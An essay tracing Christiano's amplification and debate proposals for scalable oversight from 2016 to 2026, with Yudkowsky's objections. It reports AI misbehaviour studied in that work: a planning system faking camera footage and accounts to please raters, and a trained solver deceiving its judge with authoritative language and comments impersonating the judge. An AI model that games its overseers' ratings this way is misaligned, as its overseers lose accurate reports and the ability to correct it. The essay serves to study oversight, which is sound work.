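On 19 March 2017 Christiano combined his proposals into a strategy for model-free reinforcement learners, which don't plan with a model of the world. ALBA, the explicit procedure of February 2016, is one implementation of it. The strategy has two building blocks:

- Reward learning with robust training turns a slow, benign overseer into a fast, benign agent. Robust here means that the agent stays benign in situations it never met in training, even if it is incompetent there.
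- Amplification turns the fast agent into a slow but more capable overseer.

The first overseer is a person, and the two steps then alternate. Christiano claimed that if both building blocks work, every agent in the series is benign, by the same kind of induction as in ALBA. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in building the blocks.

The other claim was that the last agent is as good as any that the learning algorithm can produce. Christiano needed three assumptions:

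1. For every level of capability below the maximum, amplification can carry some agent from below that level to above it.
2. A more capable agent always has a more capable amplification.
3. Training loses nothing avoidable, so the new agent can do whatever its overseer can do and the algorithm can learn.

These assumptions address the worry that ALBA's agents might keep improving without ever passing some limit. Suppose their capabilities go 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2, and the learning algorithm could reach 5. By the first assumption, some agent below 2, say one at 1.9, has an amplification above 2. The series eventually passes 1.9, and by the second assumption the next amplification is also above 2. By the third, the agent trained on that amplification is above 2 as well. The series therefore can't level off at 2 or at any other limit below 5.

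The argument depends mainly on its first assumption, that nothing obstructs amplification. Christiano had posed this as an open question five months earlier. He also warned that the whole argument rested on a "leaky abstraction" of capability. The numbers in the example simplify his version, which allows two agents to be better at different things.

### One agent that helps to train itself

Christiano expected a practical version of the scheme to merge the series into a single agent that helps to produce its own ratings, despite the danger that it would learn to distort them. A made-up example shows when distortion pays. Suppose an honest answer always earns 0.7. A manipulative answer earns 0.2 from an overseer who works independently, but 1 from an overseer who relies on the manipulative agent for advice. If a share u of the ratings is independent,

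expected reward for manipulation = 0.2u + 1 × (1 − u) = 1 − 0.8u

The agent gains from manipulation whenever u is below 0.375. To counter this, Christiano proposed that the person sometimes judge alone or consult an older copy of the agent. Programmers already used older copies to stabilize programs that learn games by playing against themselves.

Both remedies bring back part of the original series, along with its drawbacks. An unaided person may not understand the hardest decisions, and an older copy is useful only if it was honest when somebody saved it.

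### What the scheme would cost

Christiano estimated the extra cost of training with a short formula:

overhead = (extra training for reward learning and robustness) + (overseer calls per agent call) × (cost of an overseer call relative to an agent call)

He said he would be happy with

10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%

In this example, the overseer rates one decision in 10,000 and uses 1,000 times as much computation to rate it as the agent used to make it. Oversight therefore adds 10 percent to the computation, and the extra training adds another 10 percent.

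As in ALBA, the result depends heavily on how often the agent needs a rating. If the overseer had to rate one decision in a hundred, oversight would add 1% × 1000, or 1,000 percent, and training would take about eleven times the resources needed for the unaligned system. Christiano hoped that robust training would take a shrinking share of the total, since an agent doing more complicated work may not need a much more complicated idea of deferring to human control.

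Training several agents adds a further cost. With N equally expensive agents, training takes N times as long, which he thought would make the scheme unworkable. If each agent costs only 20 percent as much as the next, however, the whole series costs

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25

times as much as the last agent alone. If the 20 percent overhead also applies to every agent, the total is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 times the cost of an unaligned system. These figures were targets, since nobody had measured any of them.

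Christiano thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art model-free learners. He thought it might even apply to artificial evolution, which safety researchers had long considered especially hard to control. His largest technical doubt was whether training could be robust enough to prevent malign behaviour in general. He had recently prioritised building a practical version over further conceptual work, which he would not have done three years earlier.

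The estimate covers only components that learn end to end, and Christiano thought reinforcement learning that uses a model of the world and extensive planning would likely be an obstacle.

### An unaligned benchmark that plans

A year later, on 11 March 2018, he took up a system of that kind. His January 2017 slides had already proposed comparing each aligned system with an unaligned "benchmark". Now he described a specific benchmark and how it would fail. It has three parts that train together:

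- A predictive model learns what the system will observe after each action.
- A reward function learns to predict the scores people give to sequences of actions and predicted observations. People see the sequences that look most promising to the system.
- A policy and a value function guide a search through possible sequences. They learn from the search in roughly the way AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned from searching through moves.

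Christiano thought such a system might decisively outcompete people if its networks were powerful enough. It could consider long plans and choose the one whose predicted results people would rate highest.

For example, the system might run a factory, with people judging its plans by predicted camera footage and accounts. At first they can check the individual steps, but once the plans become too complicated, they can judge only whether the results look good. The system can produce good-looking results by running the factory well or by controlling what reaches the cameras and the accounts. The second route has fewer constraints, since a picture of a safe factory doesn't have to obey the limits of a real one. The system might also cooperate with an outside attacker who tampers with the cameras, and the search for plans would look for tampering that nobody could detect.

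People could instead reward the system for leaving them in control. But they would then have to judge whether they were in control or only felt in control, which depends on whether their information is accurate and whether the system really follows their instructions. Christiano considered both strategies unworkable for a sufficiently capable system.

The benchmark could fail even with accurate ratings. The policy and value function may learn a mixture of goals that produces good results in training but different results elsewhere. The reward function may also give very high scores to strange observations absent from training. The system can usually reach those observations only by gaining a lot of control over its surroundings, so the errors it can exploit are disproportionately dangerous.

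Christiano thought his research had a chance of producing a system that did nothing terrible and was nearly as good as this benchmark. That still required solutions to reliability and amplification, and a usable definition of the bad behaviour to prevent. The benchmark makes the demand for competitiveness specific, because a critic can point to something the benchmark does and ask how the aligned version would do it.

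Christiano and MIRI also differed over this demand. One of MIRI's example tasks was to have an AI copy a strawberry without seriously disrupting anything else. Christiano told AI Impacts that MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that did one thing, partly because it was more pessimistic. He found it odd even to define competitiveness for such a task. MIRI's choice makes sense if completing a single task could end the competition. Otherwise, somebody still has to build safe systems that match the ones doing everything else.

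### The premises in 2026

The leading systems of 2026 fit the description of prosaic AI well. Developers train very large neural networks to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve them on human or AI ratings and on tasks that a program can check. Researchers have added many techniques since 2016, but the main ingredients are still neural networks, gradient descent, data and computing power. Anthropic (2026) noted that language models were essentially chat interfaces at the time of its first safety policy, in September 2023, but could now browse the web, write and run code, use computers and act autonomously over many steps.

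Christiano's forecast was less accurate about the order of training. He expected prosaic AGI to come mainly from reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to reach superhuman performance. But the systems learn a great deal by predicting human writing before reinforcement learning begins. His March 2017 scheme doesn't directly address this first stage.

His claim that waiting would teach little seems partly right. Researchers have learned things from real systems that they could only guess at in 2016, such as how cheating on tests can lead to broader misbehaviour. But they still train systems on ratings that a capable system might exploit. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a later retrospective on reinforcement learning from human feedback, identifies two lasting difficulties: consequences are hard to evaluate, and a system that turns against its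 overseers may act too quickly for them to respond. It adds that many proposed remedies still have the same basic structure, learning from expensive evaluations of actions.

The clearest evidence of competitive pressure on safety commitments comes from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company's first scaling policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

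Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive put it more bluntly, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

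This is close to the pressure Christiano described, and cost plays a similar role. Anthropic reported that it had been able to adopt its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost, and it kept them. It dropped the unconditional promise to meet higher standards. It thought some of these, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible to meet without collective action.

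However, the case is imperfect evidence. The explanation comes from Anthropic, which benefits from having fewer obligations, and the company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It also gave other reasons, including a political climate hostile to regulation and tests that couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. And most of the burdens involved came from pausing or from security, whereas Christiano was mainly concerned with the burden of training a system to be aligned.

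*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* presents a more pessimistic view of competition, in which alignment always lags behind capability. Whenever people learn how to align their AI better, someone nearby can use a few new insights about capability to push ahead. On this view, even a method that adds little overhead may arrive too late. Christiano's standard addresses the overhead of using a method once it exists, but not the time needed to find one.

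Competition has also sometimes spread precautions. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic aims to follow its own industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which costs a company far less than a pause.

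## From the blog to the 2018 papers on amplification and debate

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, gave Christiano a working example of the cycle he had in mind. On 19 October 2017 he published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, in which he called the program a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy. Within a year he and his colleagues at OpenAI had turned the proposals on his blog into two papers with experiments.

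### A network that learns from its own search

AlphaGo Zero learns two functions of the board. The function p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates which player will win. To choose a move, the program uses p and v to guide 1,600 steps of tree search, which explores how the game might continue. Training adjusts p to predict the chosen move without the search.

Suppose p gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.3. The search finds a strong reply to A and settles on B, so training raises the probability p gives B. When a similar position comes up, the search starts from a better guess and can use its 1,600 steps on more promising lines. It may then find a move better than B, which becomes p's new training target.

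In Christiano's terms, the search amplifies the network and the training distils the result. He hoped that letting a well-meaning policy think for longer would keep a system aligned. He didn't want to copy tree search, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment. A year earlier he had judged amplification less tractable than his other research problems, but he now thought researchers could already work on a version that keeps a system aligned.

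The comparison with AlphaGo Zero breaks down over feedback. A game of Go always ends, and the rules determine a winner even if both players move at random. Charlie Steiner, a reader of the republished post, pointed out that this keeps the network from drifting away from reality. Human questions have no such rules for settling which answer is right. If a person asks an assistant whether a city should build a tram line, and the assistant consults copies of itself, the process may settle on an answer that nothing outside it has tested. Another reader replied that the chain of questions must eventually reach a person with nobody left to consult. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was in a real sense better grounded and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the experiments that followed.

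A reader called Ofer was more worried about the training half of the cycle. Ordinary supervised learning isn't safe in general, and Ofer expected learning restricted to safe methods to produce much weaker systems. Ofer gave a developer only a 10 percent chance of building an aligned agent this way if it could take up to five times as long as building an unrestricted one, and a 60 percent chance if it could take up to a hundred times as long. Christiano was more hopeful about the overall outcome, and in the same discussion he put the chance that things would be fine without any coordination at about 50 percent.

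The cycle got its usual name from Ajeya Cotra's exposition "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which appeared on Christiano's blog. habryka (2018), in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, recommended it to LessWrong readers on 5 March 2018. Cotra reduced the scheme to one repeated line:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Here H is the human overseer and A is the agent in training. Cotra said explicitly that this was a template, since no procedure for either step was yet known to preserve alignment.

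### Training without an answer key

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (October 2018), Christiano and colleagues tested whether the cycle could be stable without an outside source of correct answers. X is the agent in training, and Amplify^H(X) is a human expert H working with several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H asks X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then gives a final answer. Training adjusts X to predict that final answer directly.

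H would have to answer far too many questions alone, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the program records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
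4. X trains to produce the same answers in one step.

As in the 2014 bootstrapping loop, X first learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided, and H then uses X's help to answer harder ones. X does not have to divide questions as H does, because the subquestions serve only to produce training data.

### One question by hand

The easiest of the paper's tasks to follow is permutation powering. A permutation σ sends each element of a set to another element, and the question is where an element ends up after k moves. Take a small example with eight elements:

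1 → 3 → 5 → 2 → 7 → 1

4 → 6 → 8 → 4

Suppose the question is where element 1 ends up after 13 moves, written σ¹³(1). H never sees the whole permutation. It can look up a single move and knows two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, H takes six moves, then six more, then one:

1. H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 3.
2. H asks X for σ⁶(3), and X answers 5.
3. H looks up σ(5), which is 2, and answers 2.

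X then trains on the question σ¹³(1) with the answer 2. It could answer the two subquestions because it had already trained on sixth powers, using answers that H had built from third powers in the same way. H can work out third powers without X, by looking up three single moves. Each context contains a new random permutation, so X can't memorize where element 1 goes.

Mistakes can spread upward through the same steps. If X gets third powers right 99 percent of the time, an answer that needs two of them is right about 98 percent of the time. If X copied every error, accuracy would fall to about 85 percent after four doublings, because the answer would then depend on sixteen third powers. Christiano and colleagues observed small losses in accuracy. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, and X was always less accurate than the amplified system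 it imitated. These losses didn't stop X from learning to answer the harder questions.

### Five tasks and a comparison

The paper used five tasks, each with its own way of dividing a question. A hand-written program played H in all of them.

| Task | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k moves? | Makes half the moves, twice | 7,000 |
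| Expression evaluation | What is the value of x in a list of definitions? | Evaluates the two variables that define x | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs matching a pattern? | Fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the tree containing x? | Finds a point on the way to the label and asks about that | 20,000 |
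| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Finds the next point on the route, asks how far that is from y, and adds 1 | 24,000 |

The shortest path task shows that a useful subquestion needn't be smaller than the original. To find the next point on the route, H first asks X the same question. H then gets another candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, asks how far each candidate is from the destination, and keeps the closer one. X's guesses improve because H can compare two of them, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero's search improves on the network's first choice of move. When the replies contradict each other, H can return a question mark instead of an answer.

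Christiano and colleagues compared this method with ordinary supervised learning, in which X trains on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because the program had to generate the answers as well as learn from them. But it needed only tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to divide a question, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples.

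That difference is the paper's most useful result, because it suggests that people could teach a system how to break problems down with much less effort than supplying all the solutions. However, the rules for dividing these problems are short and exact. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, and learning to imitate a person's decisions might itself require a good language model.

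### What the paper kept and what it left out

The experiments kept the central idea of the blog posts, that a weak system can help produce the training signal for a stronger one. As in meta-execution, H saw only small parts of each problem. The experiments trained a single agent, X, that helped to train itself, which Christiano had expected to be more practical than ALBA's separate generations. To keep training stable, the program took help from an average of X's recent versions, which resembles Christiano's earlier suggestion of consulting an older copy.

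Much of what made the earlier proposals ambitious was missing:

- **Approval.** X learned to predict answers, not to earn high ratings. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important uses would need a reward function learned from the amplified system.
- **The worst case.** They measured average accuracy on test questions and didn't search for inputs that might make X behave badly. Training moved on to larger problems once X predicted 85 percent of its targets correctly, which is nowhere near the failure rates that Christiano's work on reliability called for.
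- **Human judgment.** No person divided a question or combined the answers. The paper says plainly that its experiments don't shed any light on whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

The case for realistic tasks therefore rested on an example about judging two designs for a city's transit system. A person could ask copies of X to estimate construction costs, find groups of passengers each design would serve badly, and look for risks. The person could then weigh the findings. Dividing the work this way needn't be efficient, because if ten copies do even 10 percent better than one, their answer is still worth learning from. Christiano and colleagues also noted that copies of X, unlike the members of a human organization, have no office politics or competing careers. This seems a fair argument that dividing work often helps, but it doesn't show that the gains continue until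 the system can do things no person understands, which is where the method would matter most.

OpenAI's announcement of 22 October 2018, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, described the idea as in its very early stages. A month later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed a related method, recursive reward modeling, in which agents help people evaluate later agents.

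### Imitating the team or pleasing it

The 2018 paper trained X to imitate the amplified system, whereas ALBA trained each agent on ratings. A reader of Cotra's exposition asked for separate names for the two designs, and thought only the imitating one was safe. Suppose the first assistant is useless and each person has two copies of the latest assistant to help. After one round the assistant imitates one person, after two rounds three people, after three rounds seven, and after n rounds a group of 2ⁿ − 1. However large the group, the assistant only does what people in it would do, whereas an assistant that learns to maximize the group's ratings could do things none of them would.

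Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, made the distinction standard by treating imitative and approval-based amplification as separate proposals. If M is the model and Amp(M) is a person with access to M, the training targets are

imitative: M gives the answer that Amp(M) would give

approval-based: M gives the answer that Amp(M) would rate highest

This is the choice between imitation and approval that Christiano had described in 2015, except that the person now has M's help. Neither target guarantees what M will do outside training, so Hubinger paired both with a safeguard called relaxed adversarial training. An ordinary adversary can't forge a bank's digital signature, so it can't test how M would react to a validly signed message. A relaxed adversary can instead describe the situation, such as "a message with a valid signature from the bank",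 and the overseer tries to judge from M's internal workings whether M would behave badly in it. The method depends on being able to read those workings. Hubinger also considered a version of imitative amplification in which the overseer inspects M at intervals during training.

### From rival teams of employees to a debate

In the transit example, someone still has to notice what a clever proposal leaves out. Christiano had approached this problem on his blog by imagining an employer who wants employees to design an AI. The employees are much smarter than the employer and care only about their rewards. Testing the AI won't help, because an AI that shared the employees' values would behave well while the employer was watching.

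In *Adversarial collaboration*, published on Arbital and based partly on discussions with Katja Grace, Christiano suggested hiring two teams. Team A proposes a plan, and team B earns a reward if it convinces the employer that the plan is bad. Ideally, team B would be smarter and could listen in while team A worked. Christiano expected team B to try every available trick, including frightening the employer and claiming that a fatal flaw was too subtle to explain. The employer could then declare a tie, dropping the plan without rewarding team B.

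Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control* described a version of this that people could test without any AI. A user who knows little about finance or physics has to get a correct answer from experts who don't care about the user or the truth, and the user controls only the experts' rewards. For instance, one expert could make a recommendation, a second could argue against it, and the user could reward whichever was more persuasive. Christiano proposed trying this with a few experts and a judge for two to eight hours. He warned that the results might look too good, because human experts tend to argue politely and may not be very good at deception.

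Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, made a version of this a training method for AI. They had arrived at it while trying to understand amplification better, and published it five months before the amplification paper. The game has five parts:

1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements.
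4. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss.

The agents train by playing many such games against copies of themselves. After training, a user needs only the answer from the second step. OpenAI compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

Suppose that in a debate about where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge knew about neither the problem nor the solution, but can now take both into account when comparing the destinations. Alice can't then switch to Hawaii, because abandoning Alaska would concede that Bob's answer was better.

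The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, an agent whose only goal is to win should tell the truth.

### How a limited judge can settle a very large question

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how much such a judge could achieve. They replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They also assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly. The judge's reach then grows with the number of statements:

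- With no statements, H has to answer alone. It can solve the problems in the class P.
- With one statement, H can check a solution that it couldn't have found. This gives the class NP, which includes problems such as filling in a very large sudoku.
- With two statements, Alice proposes something and Bob looks for an objection. Alice wins if some proposal survives every possible objection.
- If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

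In symbols, Alice is right when

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice chooses the even-numbered statements and Bob the odd-numbered ones. There may be exponentially many possible debates, but H sees only the one the players choose.

One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes:

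1. Alice claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half.
2. She claims one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes 13 to 16.
3. She claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes the last pair.
4. She has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge tested one number and checked a few sums, whereas counting directly would have meant testing all sixteen numbers. A debate about the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take only about a hundred rounds. If Alice had given the correct count, six, Bob would not have reached a false statement, whichever ranges he disputed.

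Complexity theory connects the two papers. Computer scientists can define the class PSPACE by adversarial games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or by recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. Debate has an advantage when there are many options. An amplified system that picks the best of 1,024 destinations by comparing them in pairs needs ten levels of questions. In a debate, Alice proposes a destination and Bob only has to name a better one. On the other hand, amplification has an independent copy answer each subquestion, while in a debate the answer comes from an agent with a position to defend.

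Irving and colleagues emphasized that all this is an analogy. People make mistakes that H does not, and no real debater has unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) partly solved the second problem by describing games in which the honest side has the advantage even when its computing time is limited.

Debates between people revealed a more persistent problem. *Writeup*, a later progress report on debate, treated such games as a test of whether non-experts can give experts a reason to be helpful. In debates about physics, an expert could usually argue for a false answer without making the judge suspicious or enabling an equally good expert to identify the flawed step. This undermines the strategy in the prime-counting game, which depends on Bob always knowing which half contains the lie.

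### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper's one formal experiment used no language. The debaters saw an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but the judge didn't. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels of the digit, four or six in total, and the judge picked the digit that best fitted those pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them.

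The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. In half the experiments, the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start. In the rest, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge given random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
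| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns show the share of images on which the honest debater won. Commitment helps because the honest debater can choose pixels to rule out one particular lie. Preventing Alice from changing her answer in the holiday debate helps for the same reason. The benefit doesn't come only from reducing ten possible digits to two, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any of them succeeded.

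Honest agents had an advantage here, but the result is weak evidence about trained debaters, because these agents found their moves by tree search, with direct access to the judge, to approximate perfect play. The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only marked pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't point to an empty space to show that a 5 wasn't an 8.

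Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater revealing one pixel. In informal games they found it extremely hard to lie. They worried more about questions on which the judge already has an opinion, since people tend to accept arguments that support their beliefs. They admitted that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous.

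### Debate as a training method in 2026

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the most informative recent test, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Earlier experiments had mostly tested whether reading a debate helps a judge. In this one, the researchers trained a model by debate and observed what it learned.

The model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each final answer was correct. In ordinary training, the solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that were in its favour. In debate training, a copy of the model acted as a critic, which read the solution and wrote an objection before the judge voted. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

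Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. Its rewards kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. It claimed that problems were flawed, used authoritative language and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, these comments appeared about 90 percent of the time. With a critic, those tricks mostly disappeared, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver kept its gains.

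The highest accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 percent

of what the weak judge had cost. The improvement in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues considered the stability more important. Where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training in time.

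The experiment supports the 2018 claim about lying, but only under certain conditions. When the critic could write without a length limit, it won almost every game with long objections that impressed the judge. The researchers had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words, and thought that without a restriction like this, debaters would by default learn to exploit the judge. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply undid much of the damage. The critic also had trouble learning to persuade the judge of the truth, even when the researchers rewarded it for doing so.

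Other results point to similar conditions. A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, also raised accuracy, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that, without training, a critic seems to help only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mathematics is a favourable subject because a wrong step is usually indisputably wrong.

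### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants on whether debate can correct a person's existing beliefs. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief, for example that no such aircraft had ever existed. In the main experiment, each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

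Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer instead, accuracy did not really change (51.3 to 48.8 percent). The improvement after debate is encouraging because the two debaters were equally capable and one always argued for something false. But a judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 57.6 percent is still a poor basis for training. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

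Irving and colleagues had suggested that several judges might do better than one. Carro and colleagues found some support for this when weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. AI judges gained much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one.

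There is some evidence that the honest debater has a natural advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded judges more often when they defended what they already believed. But in direct comparisons, the models' arguments for the opposite view were rated clearer and more relevant, so a judge who rewards well-made arguments could favour the wrong side.

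### The nearest recent tests of amplification

Amplification has had less direct testing. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the full 2018 cycle with people dividing up the questions. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) covers only the first half of the cycle, getting better answers from a weak model while it runs. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines partial information from specialists in different fields to supervise tasks that no single expert can check from beginning to end. Like amplification, it divides supervision among people, but it doesn't build each overseer from copies of the system being trained.

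The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer in one respect to approval-based amplification, in which a model M learns from the ratings of an overseer who can consult M. The solver trained on verdicts from a judge helped by a copy of the solver, and the copy improved as training went on. Unlike in amplification, the helper was the solver's opponent. The experiment suggests that a weak overseer can keep control of a stronger model for longer with the model's own help. But the judge was another AI, and it didn't ask questions or combine partial answers. The experiment therefore didn't test that part of amplification, which Christiano and colleagues had also replaced with a program in 2018.

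## Objections to amplification in 2018 and after

The 2018 experiments used a short program to divide questions, so they did not show whether people could do the same for hard problems. Yudkowsky had already argued that people probably couldn't, at least not in a way that kept the result safe. He wrote his objections in March 2018 and published them that May with Christiano's replies inserted.

Yudkowsky admired the scheme's idea of copying a good person exactly, which he thought avoided the usual failures of reinforcement learning. An exact copy would be as good as the original, while a reinforcement learner that maximizes a person's approval has an incentive to trick that person. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. But he doubted whether anyone could make good enough copies, and he worried about what would happen when the copies were combined.

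### Choices that don't fit together

Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that he had never seen a concrete version of the scheme in which every part worked at once. It seemed to him that Christiano's answers to individual objections made other difficulties worse.

| Choice | What it helps | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Let the people work for months, not a day | They can understand difficult subjects | Collecting enough examples for training |
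| Copy people exactly | The copies keep their good intentions | Building the copier, which must be extremely capable |
| Copy people roughly | A weaker, safer AI can do it | Knowing that the intentions survive |
| Train many predictors and compare them | Dishonest predictors get caught | Keeping the cost competitive |

A Go program that beats a master is easier to build than one that imitates him so well that scholars can't tell the difference. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to copy people exactly would probably be smarter than anyone alive, so developers would need a safe superintelligence before they could begin amplification.

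Christiano had once suggested training a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one was honest, and testing them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated what this would take. Suppose a dishonest predictor needs to slip in a false message only about one time in a million. It then gives the true messages almost the same probability as an honest predictor does, and each comparison with a real person counts only slightly against it:

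odds against the dishonest predictor after n comparisons ≈ e^(n / 1,000,000)

Seven million comparisons give odds of about 1,100 to 1. Yudkowsky doubled the number because a few of a million predictors would do well by luck. If each comparison takes a person one day, 14 million would take about 38,000 years of work.

Christiano guessed that a few comparisons per bad predictor would be enough, but he had given up on large collections of predictors for other reasons. He preferred verification and methods for seeing how a model works. His critic Yudkowsky would have accepted a twentyfold slowdown, but Christiano thought even a tenfold one "almost totally doomed".

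Christiano agreed that most of these difficulties were real, but he wrote that nobody claimed to have solved alignment and that the main question was which directions were most promising. Yudkowsky didn't expect a finished plan either, and admitted that he couldn't point to a MIRI paper that would align an AGI. The disagreement had changed little by 2019, when AI Impacts reported that MIRI thought Christiano's proposals obscured the core difficulty and that Christiano wasn't yet convinced there was one. To settle this objection, someone would have to write down a single version that specifies every quantity, including working time, accuracy, number of examples and slowdown, and check whether the numbers are compatible. Christiano's cost formula of March 2017 includes only some of these quantities.

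### Training for X and getting something like X

Suppose a developer trains an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves cubes, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals. A careless team needs only the first test. Yudkowsky guessed that difficulties of this kind would together add about two years to a careful team's work.

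Christiano never expected to have an exact copy of a person, which would do only what the person does. He relied on informed oversight to spot a hidden purpose in an action, and on separate work to find or rule out inputs that would make an agent behave terribly. He said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

Yudkowsky expanded on the point in comments on Alex Zhu's FAQ about the agenda. He expected any network trained by gradient descent to match its target only roughly, with "weird squiggles" where ordinary-looking inputs produce bizarre outputs. Computer-vision systems already had this fault, since tiny changes to a photograph could make them misclassify it. He didn't think more computing power would remove the fault.

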